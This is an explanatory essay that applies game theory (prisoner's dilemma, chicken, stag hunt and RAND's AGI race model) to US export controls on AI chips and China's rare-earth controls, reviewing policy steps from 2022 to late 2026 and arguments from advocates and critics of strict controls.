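# Export controls on AI chips as a game of chicken or a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China

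## AI chips, export controls and the three basic games

US export controls on AI chips limit the sale to China of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The United States introduced the first broad set in October 2022 and has since widened and loosened it, suspended parts of it and added new ones. China has built up its own controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Chinese plants process most of the world's supply. Each country can now either restrict (withhold goods the other needs) or share (let the other buy and use them).

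Analysts often describe the contest over AI chips with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side restricts no matter what the other does. Others see a game of chicken, in which both sides most want to avoid the outcome where neither gives way, or a stag hunt, in which both would prefer to share if each could count on the other to do the same. Still others think the order of moves matters most, because Washington restricts first and Chinese industry then learns to do without the restricted chips. These models lead to different predictions about whether the restrictions will last.

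### What an AI chip does and who makes it

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images for games. Drawing an image means doing the same small calculation for many points at once, and AI needs much the same thing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core operations of an AI model come down to multiplying grids of numbers, and that a GPU spreads this work over many small cores running side by side. Since 2017 Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market, has also built circuits into its chips specifically for multiplying these grids. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third to the result, doing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock.

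Compute is the processing power that these chips supply. Developers need it to train a model, which means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output, and again whenever somebody uses the finished model. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. By their own measurements, the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI has doubled every 1.43 years. Even if demand doubles only every ten months, faster chips alone can't meet that demand, so a developer has to add roughly 40% more chips each year or run the old ones for longer.

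The number of chips matters as well as their quality, and they are in short supply. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites analysts who find that factories, packaging lines and makers of specialised memory have struggled to keep up with demand. Only a few companies can make the chips. A government that can deny them to a rival might slow the rival's AI development.

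No country makes such a chip alone. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) trace the supply chain in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design the chips and leave the manufacturing to other companies. They use design software from Synopsys and Cadence, two more American firms, which together hold almost the entire market. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, on which the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly. ASML depends on optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German. Japanese firms supply silicon wafers and much of the other factory equipment. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the fabrication of the most advanced processors, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix dominate memory.

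China's plants assemble and test a large share of the world's chips and make many of the older types used in cars and appliances. Its buyers account for a third to a half of world demand. But China depends on other countries for the most advanced chips.

A chokepoint is a stage of the chip supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. ASML's lithography machines are the clearest example. American firms dominate chip design and design software, but companies in allied countries supply most of the lithography, fabrication and memory, so a purely domestic export ban by Washington would miss them.

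### How a US control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. It draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it change a rule without first seeking public comment. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on the day it was published, 15 January 2026. The Bureau can impose or lift controls quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

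Whether the rules cover a chip depends on performance thresholds. The bureau's main measure, total processing performance, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. This puts chips that do many rough calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer exact ones. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The January 2026 rule sets a threshold of 21,000 for this score and another of 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travel between a processor and its memory. The bandwidth threshold makes engineering sense because a fast processor sits idle when its data arrive late, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth has grown much more slowly than computing speed.

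Any advanced AI chip bound for China needs a licence, and the two lines determine how officials treat the application. If a chip exceeds either limit, they begin from a presumption of denial, which in practice means that the exporter should expect a refusal. If it stays under both, as the H200 and AMD's MI325X do, they judge the application case by case. The exporter must then certify a good deal:

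- that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders as a result;
- that shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what it ships to users in the United States;
- that the Chinese buyer will screen anybody who uses the chips remotely;
- that an independent American laboratory will check the chips before they leave.

The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, so a Chinese firm may have a better chance of getting an H200 licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. The bureau expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

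While thresholds restrict products, the Entity List restricts customers by naming companies and institutions to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. Washington added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. Three years later, it widened its restrictions from single companies to the whole Chinese semiconductor industry (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). A listed company can avoid the Entity List's restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the bureau tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign firm at least half owned by a listed party. It suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a truce with China.

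The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to goods made abroad, including in allied countries' factories, if their makers used American technology or equipment. A processor that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may never enter the United States, but the rule gives Washington a say over the sale because the chip was designed with American software and made with American tools. Natalucci and Rebucci judge the rule's reach effective because every modern chip depends at some stage on such software or tools. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) describes how the first Trump administration and then the Biden administration repeatedly amended the rule and added to the Entity List, until Chinese observers began to speak of a technology blockade.

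Chinese companies could still train models by renting time on chips in a third country, meaning any state other than the United States and China. The bureau restricted this in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the rule. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together, and the requirement also applies if an owner changes the use of the chips after buying them.

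The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers there. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the official reason was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's finding of a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries would pass chips on.

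### The steps from October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: The United States imposes controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revises.
- October 2023: The bureau issues three rules, on chips, on equipment and on additions to the Entity List, which the National Law Review summarises.
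- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widens the foreign direct product rule, and China bans exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.
- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out a worldwide licensing system, known as the AI Diffusion Rule.
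- April 2025: Washington halts sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to fit under the US limits, and China begins to license exports of some rare earths.
- May 2025: The bureau announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: Washington lets H20 sales resume, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
- September 2025: The bureau publishes the Affiliates Rule.
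- October 2025: China widens its rare-earth controls, and three weeks later the two governments agree in South Korea to stand down.
- November 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) puts the Affiliates Rule aside, and China suspends its October measures.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.
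- January 2026: The bureau moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences wherever they operate.
- 9 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January 2027, and China extends its own waivers by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).
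- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Three games with one set of numbers

The games below simplify the situation to two players, the United States and China, who each choose to restrict or share. A payoff is a number that shows how a player ranks an outcome, and each table lists the American payoff first. Only the order of the numbers matters, so a player prefers an outcome worth 4 to one worth 2, but not necessarily twice as much.

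Writers who praise or doubt the "restraint" of governments and companies can mean opposite things by the word. It can mean holding chips back, which is to restrict, or leaving a control unused, which is to share. It can also mean building powerful AI more slowly, which a country may or may not do whichever of those two moves it makes. Natalucci and Rebucci mean leaving controls unused when they deny that either side "voluntarily chooses restraint". Somebody who wants fewer chips sold to China might use the same phrase to complain about Nvidia.

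The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which the police question two suspects separately, and each suspect does better by betraying the other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China shares | China restricts |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US restricts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China shares, the United States gets 3 by sharing and 4 by restricting. If China restricts, the United States gets 1 by sharing and 2 by restricting. Restricting is therefore a dominant strategy, a move that is best for a player whatever the other does. The table is symmetrical, so the same holds for China. Both restrict, and each gets 2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. Both would be better off if both shared, since each would then get 3.

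W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the same ranking for citizens who would each rather let others pay for national defence. A state solves this problem by taxing its citizens, but the United States and China have no authority above them that could force them to cooperate.

Chicken comes from a story of two drivers who speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. The payoff table differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the cell where neither side cooperates, which in chicken is the worst outcome for both.

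| Chicken | China shares | China restricts |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US restricts | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If China shares, the United States still does better to restrict, getting 4 rather than 3. But if China restricts, the United States now does better to share, getting 1 rather than 0, so neither move is dominant any more. There are two equilibria in which the players pick a definite move. In each, one country restricts while the other shares, and each country prefers the one in which it restricts. There is also an equilibrium in which both countries choose at random, each restricting half the time. If China does this, the United States can expect 2 from either move and has no reason to prefer one. When both do it, they end up in the worst cell, where both restrict, a quarter of the time, though that fraction depends on the exact payoffs and not just on their order.

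In both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, a player's best outcome is to restrict while the other shares, and the second best is for both to share. The games differ only in the worst outcome, which is sharing while the other restricts in the prisoner's dilemma and mutual restriction in chicken. A government that would rather live without rare earths than give up its chip controls is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that would rather give up the controls is in a game of chicken.

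The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag together, but not if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | China shares | China restricts |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US restricts | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, if China shares, the United States gets 4 by sharing and 3 by restricting, so it shares. If China restricts, the United States gets 1 by sharing and 2 by restricting, so it restricts. Each side wants to match the other, so there are two equilibria in definite moves, one where both share and one where both restrict. Mutual sharing is better for both, but with these payoffs a player should share only if it thinks the chance that the other will share is above one half. At exactly one half, either move is worth 2.5, so there is a third equilibrium in which both players share with that probability. The stag hunt differs from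 the prisoner's dilemma in the order of the two best outcomes, because mutual sharing is now better for a player than restricting while the other shares.

The two governments need not be playing the same game. If the United States has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and China has those of chicken, the United States restricts whatever China does, and China, knowing this, does best to share. The United States then gets 4 and China gets 1. If their preferences are swapped, China gets 4 and the United States gets 1. Much of the argument over chips is about which country could better bear a complete mutual cut-off.

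Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, compared the two better-known games in 1971 in *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics*. He used the prisoner's dilemma to model arms races and the wider problem that one state's precautions frighten another, and chicken to model crises, in which each party tries to make the other back down. In the dilemma, a state may restrict out of ambition or out of fear that the other will. In chicken, that fear is a reason not to restrict, so a state restricts only in the hope of winning.

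Snyder also saw that both games depend on credibility, but of different kinds. In a prisoner's dilemma a state has to make the other trust that it will cooperate, while in chicken it has to make the other fear that it will not give way. Either game may call for commitment, a step that makes a promise or threat believable because breaking it would hurt the state that made it. A commitment never to lift an export control helps in chicken but does harm in a prisoner's dilemma if the aim is mutual sharing.

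His comparison also suggests how to tell from the record which game the two governments are playing. In both games, a player restricts when it expects the other to share, so the useful evidence is what a government does when it is sure the other will restrict. It will also restrict if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but will give way if it is chicken.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on two-by-two payoff tables. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that the harder problem is how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. This criticism has some force here because the tables assume a single simultaneous choice, while the United States and China have been responding to each other's moves for four years. Oye (1985), in *Explaining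 Cooperation Under Anarchy*, keeps the simple games but adds repetition. If the players will meet again, each can reward sharing and punish restriction, provided it can tell which the other has chosen. That is not always easy with chips, because a licence policy is public but the number of licences officials grant under it may not be.

### When a control holds

The games model what governments choose, and a government can choose to restrict without achieving much. A control holds if it stays in law, sellers and buyers obey it, and it still denies the target a capability. It erodes if it gradually fails any of these conditions. A government can repeal it or grant generous licences, sellers and buyers can evade it, and the target can make or find a substitute. An equilibrium in which both sides restrict predicts only that the controls stay in law, because the games leave out the choices of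 smugglers and chip engineers.

The test of law is not always simple to apply. Exporters still needed a licence for an H200 after January 2026, but the easier review policy made that requirement much weaker. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent changes in US policy could cut the performance gap between controlled chips and those available to controlled countries from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. The Affiliates Rule remains on the books, but exporters do not have to follow it while it is suspended, so for now it does not hold. It will take effect again automatically on 10 January 2027 unless the bureau acts again.

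The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the remote-access rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Some of what the rule now restricts may have been lawful before. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about whether earlier deployments were legal contestable. If the firm is right, some Chinese companies got compute abroad without anyone breaking a rule, so the earlier restrictions failed to deny them that capability even though everyone complied.

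Denial is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what China would have had without the control. In late 2025 Huawei launched the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor fabricated by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and the most advanced chip made in China at the time. Lee cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which rated the chip's performance as equal to that of a flagship Android phone three years older. That lag is sizeable, but it is for a phone chip and doesn't establish how far behind China's AI chips are.

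## The prisoner's dilemma view: each side restricts whatever the other does

A government can keep a control without knowing exactly how much the control denies the other side. If each government does better by restricting whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the controls also need no treaty to stay in place.

Those who think the United States and China are in this position usually point to the two countries' rivalry over AI. If the first country to build very capable AI would gain a large and lasting advantage, selling a rival the chips to get there first looks like a bad trade at almost any price.

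### RAND's model of the race

The most explicit version of this reasoning comes from RAND, an American research institute. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. The model covers how fast countries develop AI and does not include export controls.

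Without knowing the other's choice, each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less priority to reducing the risks. One country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, the value of adopting AGI that somebody else has built. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is still first with probability x, which is less than one half.

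Accelerating also brings dangers, such as an AI system that nobody can control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers. Abraham and colleagues represent these dangers as a cost c, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

They work only with symbols, but numbers make the result easier to see. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. The table gives one country's payoff for three values of c.

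| What the countries do | Payoff to this country | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 88 | 78 | 63 |
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| The other accelerates alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 52 | 42 | 27 |

When c = 10, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline gets 70 by doing the same and 78 by accelerating. If its rival accelerates, the country gets 42 by keeping to the baseline and 60 by accelerating. Accelerating is therefore the dominant strategy, so both countries accelerate and get 60 each, although they would each get 70 if both kept to the baseline.

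The reason is that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Being first is worth 60 more than being second, so those 30 percentage points are worth 18, which is more than the cost of 10. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With c = 25, the cost is larger than 18 and the condition fails. If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country now gets 70 by doing the same and 63 by accelerating, so it keeps to the baseline. If the rival accelerates, the country still does too, because it gets 45 by accelerating and 27 by staying at the baseline. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same ranking of outcomes as the stag hunt. A country should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 72%, which is 18 divided by 25. Two countries that both prefer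 the slower pace could easily trust each other less than that.

If the rival accelerates, a country gains 18 by accelerating too, whatever the value of c. Both countries suffer c either way, so a country that stays slow gives up its even chance of winning without becoming any safer. For the same reason, the model can produce a game of chicken only if c is negative, which is implausible because it would mean that a reckless race made AGI safer.

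The result depends on the assumption that two reckless racers are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues say later work could change. If the harm is 10 with one reckless racer and 30 with two, a country gets 40 when both accelerate and 42 if it stays slow while the other accelerates. The four payoffs are then 78, 70, 42 and 40, which makes the game chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

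### From faster AI to withheld chips

The model can be applied to export controls by replacing accelerating with restricting, which has a similar purpose. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the controls as half of a "paired strategy". They cut the compute available to China, while American industrial policy and foreign partnerships increase the compute available to the United States. The variable x becomes the probability that a country reaches AGI first if it shares while its rival restricts, and A and B can keep their meaning.

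Suppose first that restricting has no cost (c = 0). Restricting is still dominant, since a country gets 88 instead of 70 if the other shares, and 70 instead of 52 if the other restricts. But there is no dilemma, because each country gets 70 whether both share or both restrict. The two payoffs add up to 140 in every cell, so one country's gain is the other's loss and they have nothing to negotiate about. Even a critic of the controls, writing in Fortune (2025), allows that they might make some sense if they had no cost, since they make AI development at least a little more expensive for China.

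Restrictions must do some harm for this to be a prisoner's dilemma, and one obvious harm is lost trade. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, puts Nvidia's losses from new restrictions at $8 billion of sales in a single quarter. Chinese buyers lose as well, because they wanted the chips more than the money they would have spent on them. This fits the model fairly well, as both countries lose when either restricts.

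The other possible source is added risk, since a China that can't buy chips might race harder and take less care, or the two countries might move closer to war. But restricting could also lower the risk. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a country can stay ahead either by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He suggested that with a two-year lead, American companies might spend six months making their systems safe, but he admitted that the plan might be futile.

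In RAND's model, a country gives up safety to accelerate, whereas Amodei wants to restrict chips to make more safety possible. If he is right, restricting chips adds little risk or even reduces it, so most or all of the cost c has to come from lost trade.

Abraham and colleagues keep the cost c the same whether one country accelerates or both do, but trade losses grow when both sides impose restrictions. When one government withholds chips and the other responds by withholding rare earths, they lose two trades instead of one. A large enough second loss turns the game into chicken, just as a cost of 30 did above.

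The two countries' restrictions may also differ in strength. Abraham and colleagues treat the players as identical and leave unequal payoffs to later work. American controls directly reduce the compute that Chinese developers can buy, while a shortage of rare earths might do less to slow American AI. Suppose that withholding chips still shifts the odds by 30 percentage points but withholding minerals shifts them by only 5, with c fixed at 10. China would gain 3 and lose 10 by restricting first, so it wouldn't start. Once the United States has restricted, China loses the 10 whether or not it retaliates, and retaliating gains it 3.

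Both countries then restrict, and the United States gets 75 while China gets 45. The United States prefers this to the 70 it gets if both share, so it has no reason to trade its controls away. Political scientists use the term "deadlock" when a player prefers mutual restriction to mutual sharing. Deadlock makes restrictions even more durable than a prisoner's dilemma does, because the player wouldn't want an agreement even if somebody could enforce it. The United States has this preference only if losing rare earths does it little harm.

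Restricting can stop being the dominant choice as the controls erode. With c = 10 and the other numbers as before, the condition for dominance holds only while x is below one third. If smugglers or Chinese chipmakers supply enough of what the controls deny, x rises towards one half and the advantage from restricting shrinks. At x = 0.45 the advantage is 3, well below the cost of 10. A government might then keep the control out of habit, or because its rival is also restricting, but it would no longer have a reason to restrict against a rival that shares.

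### What repetition changes

Repetition can support sharing, as Oye argued, but only if the players are patient enough. How patient they must be depends on the payoffs, which are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table. Their sizes now matter as well as their order.

Suppose each country follows a "grim trigger" strategy, sharing until the other restricts and then restricting forever. A country that restricts first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 1, but gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 1 each time. Let d be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the current one, so that the round after next counts for d², and so on. The later losses add up to d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d), which is at least as large as the gain if d is one half or more. A government that cares about next year at least half as much as about this year would therefore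 keep sharing.

This works only if there is no known last round. If both governments knew that the tenth round was the last, they would restrict in it, since nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to share in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game never ends, or nobody knows when it will end, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, a result known as the folk theorem. But if each country expects the other to restrict forever, each does best to restrict, however patient it is.

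In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a last round with an unknown date. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive and the countries play again. With probability 1 − p, it arrives, the game ends, and they receive the payoffs from the table. Until then, they collect returns from ordinary progress. Each gets C if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

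Consider first two countries that pick a speed and stay with it until AGI arrives. Both can stay at the baseline if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the earlier numbers and c = 10, the second bracket is 18 − 10, or 8. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, C has to exceed F by more than 8. If the chance is one in ten, C has to exceed F by only about 0.9. Income earned before AGI arrives matters more when AGI is far off, but a country in a prisoner's dilemma must still earn more at the baseline than by accelerating alone. This is plausible for chips, because an exporter that keeps selling collects revenue every year that it would give up by restricting.

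The countries can do better with a grim trigger. Rearranged, the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive is

(p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) + c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side represents the benefits of continued cooperation, which are better interim returns in later rounds and no shared danger at the end. The right side represents what a country gains by breaking away, which is better odds if AGI arrives in that round and one round of higher interim returns if it doesn't. After that, the other country accelerates too and the advantage is gone.

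With interim returns of 4 for F, 3 for C and 2 for D, and c still at 10, cooperation survives if the chance that AGI arrives in any one round is below about 55%. If c is 5, the chance has to be below about 32%. If p is close enough to 1, cooperation survives whenever C is larger than D.

In practice, a round lasts about as long as a country needs to notice that the other has broken the arrangement and to respond. If inspectors can spot a breach within a month rather than a year, AGI is less likely to arrive before the other country can punish the breach. Abraham and colleagues put heavy weight on verification for this reason.

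Someone who expects AGI soon will doubt that repeating the game will lead to cooperation. In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei placed the critical period in 2026 or 2027, or at the latest 2030, and called a horizon of 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant". If he is right, a threat to withhold chips or minerals throughout the 2030s would do little to deter anyone now.

### The advocates of strict controls

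Amodei is among the most prominent advocates, and his argument closely fits RAND's model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. If China could get them, he argued, both powers would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would be ahead at least for a while, and because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That would make A much larger than B. He wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance and that everyone, including China, should benefit from AI in science and medicine.

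A year later, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", so in the model, withholding them makes x small. He concluded that the United States should "absolutely not be selling chips, chip-making tools, or datacenters" to the Chinese Communist Party. At the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month, he criticised the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the policy.

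Amodei describes a dilemma about the speed of AI development, not about chip sales. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries are neck and neck, it is rational for both to keep pushing forward, and the United States faces "a very bad dilemma where there are no options". Nothing in his case suggests that the United States would be better off if it sold chips to China and China sold it minerals in return, so his ranking of the outcomes looks more like deadlock than a prisoner's dilemma.

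Senators from both parties also want stricter rules. According to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, said in November 2026 that Nvidia had won approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, some to companies with reported military links. They called for "immediate action to close export control loopholes". Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, urged Congress to pass three bipartisan bills to limit China's access to American technology.

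Some advocates conclude that restricting is the safer choice whatever China does. If Beijing would be content to depend on American chips, withholding them denies it compute. If it wants to replace them with its own, selling helps its AI developers in the meantime and doesn't stop the replacement. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that China is already pursuing both, with its companies buying high-end American compute while the state subsidises domestic chips. Beijing knows that Washington could cut it off at any time, so a pause in the controls wouldn't persuade it to stop developing its own chips. Strict controls would therefore add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency but would slow its AI development.

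History gives this some support. *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, calls the hope of keeping China "hooked" on American technology "fanciful". China has spent more than $150 billion since 2014 on building its own semiconductor industry, and in 2015 Xi Jinping introduced the Made in China 2025 plan to reduce its reliance on the West. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) adds that the controls leave Chinese companies with weaker substitutes. To match an American system, they need more chips and electricity and larger data centres, which makes it harder for them to compete on cost.

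This is a good argument against the claim that sales would keep China dependent, but it doesn't quite prove that restricting is dominant in the game between the two governments. The argument covers China's choice between buying American chips and building its own, and China can do either while still exporting rare earths. Restricting is dominant only if the United States also does better by restricting when China cuts off those exports. Someone who thinks a long mineral cut-off would be worse than selling the chips can accept everything the advocates say about self-sufficiency and still reject the prisoner's dilemma view.

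### Whether talk of a race creates the race

The main objection to the whole approach is that governments race because people keep telling them they are in a race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a version of this objection. He criticizes the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win at AI, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", rather than chip controls as such. He argues that the belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead will last, that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that getting there first brings more security than the rush takes away.

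The first bears directly on the RAND model. Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a site where users compare the answers of rival models. If the runner-up catches up within months, B can't be far below A. If B rises from 40 to 80 in the example, the edge from accelerating falls from 18 to 6, and the countries are in a coordination game even with c = 10.

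Amodei expects a lead to compound once AI does much of the work of building better AI. The narrow gap in early 2025 doesn't rule that out, because Abiri's measurements come from before any such compounding. Amodei also denied that the strong models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed the controls to be failing. The company reportedly had about 50,000 chips, and he doubted that anyone had designed the controls to stop purchases on that scale rather than in the millions.

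Abiri also describes "self-fulfilling cycles", in which talk of an arms race justifies the behaviour that makes both countries less secure. Each becomes wary of binding limits in case they restrain it more than its rival. Washington rejects strict international caps on advanced models in favour of export controls, while Beijing warns against any framework that might contain its progress. Abiri notes that when governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 to discuss the dangers of AI, their declaration bound them only to meet again.

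*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further and casts doubt on whether there is a race yet. At least in public, China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but it might feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

Whether talk can have this effect depends on the game, because a country's expectations about its rival affect its best choice in a coordination game but not in a true prisoner's dilemma. With c = 25, a country that is 80% sure of its rival's restraint keeps to the baseline, and one that is only 70% sure accelerates. A few speeches about winning the race could lower a country's confidence by that much. Talk might also change how governments see the payoffs, if it persuades them that the prize for coming first is enormous or the danger slight. Abiri's objection is therefore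 strongest if the underlying payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

Advocates of controls can reply that China was pursuing its own chips long before the United States restricted a whole industry in 2022, and the evidence from 2014 and 2015 is solid. Heritage also cites Xi's 2020 instructions to replace imports, but Washington had already put Huawei on the Entity List by then, so those may have been partly a response. Abiri himself quotes Xi calling on China in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. This makes it hard to blame the chip controls for China's ambitions, but it is weaker evidence that China would have raced towards AGI anyway, since a country can want a domestic chip industry for many other reasons.

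Both sides of this argument accept that the two governments could come to see the danger differently. Abraham and colleagues find that the incentives shift towards cooperation if both governments come to believe that the risks of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first, and if each can verify what the other is doing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say the risks are already that large. They expect the present course of AI development to end in human extinction unless governments change it. They think an American drive for AI dominance carries a high risk of war and of losing control of the technology, and they prefer an internationally agreed halt.

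Amodei told ChinaTalk that the arguments for such danger worried him but were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop. He said convincing evidence might change the game, and he advised those who want a pause to make producing it their "number one task".

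## The chicken view: the worst outcome is that neither side gives way

A government can believe it is in an AI race and still be unwilling to accept a complete cut-off. If China got no advanced chips and the United States got no rare earths, each might lose more than it would by giving way. The contest would then be a game of chicken, and each government would restrict exports only as long as it expected the other to back down.

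### What a complete cut-off would cost

Most of the value of rare earths lies in permanent magnets, which go into electric cars, industrial motors, wind turbines and data centres. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China produced 91% of the world's refined magnet rare earths and 94% of the magnets made from them. It also estimates that if China fully enforced the controls it announced in October 2025, production worth $6.5 trillion a year outside China would be at risk, including over $3 trillion in the car industry. It puts direct losses in the United States at more than $1.5 trillion.

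These numbers measure the value of goods that depend on the materials, so they probably overstate the loss. Companies would use up stocks, redesign products and pay more for what they could still find. But a carmaker can't finish a car without its magnets, however little they cost. After China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths in April 2025, exports fell so sharply that some carmakers cut production or briefly closed plants. Nvidia lost $8 billion of sales in one quarter, which looks small by comparison.

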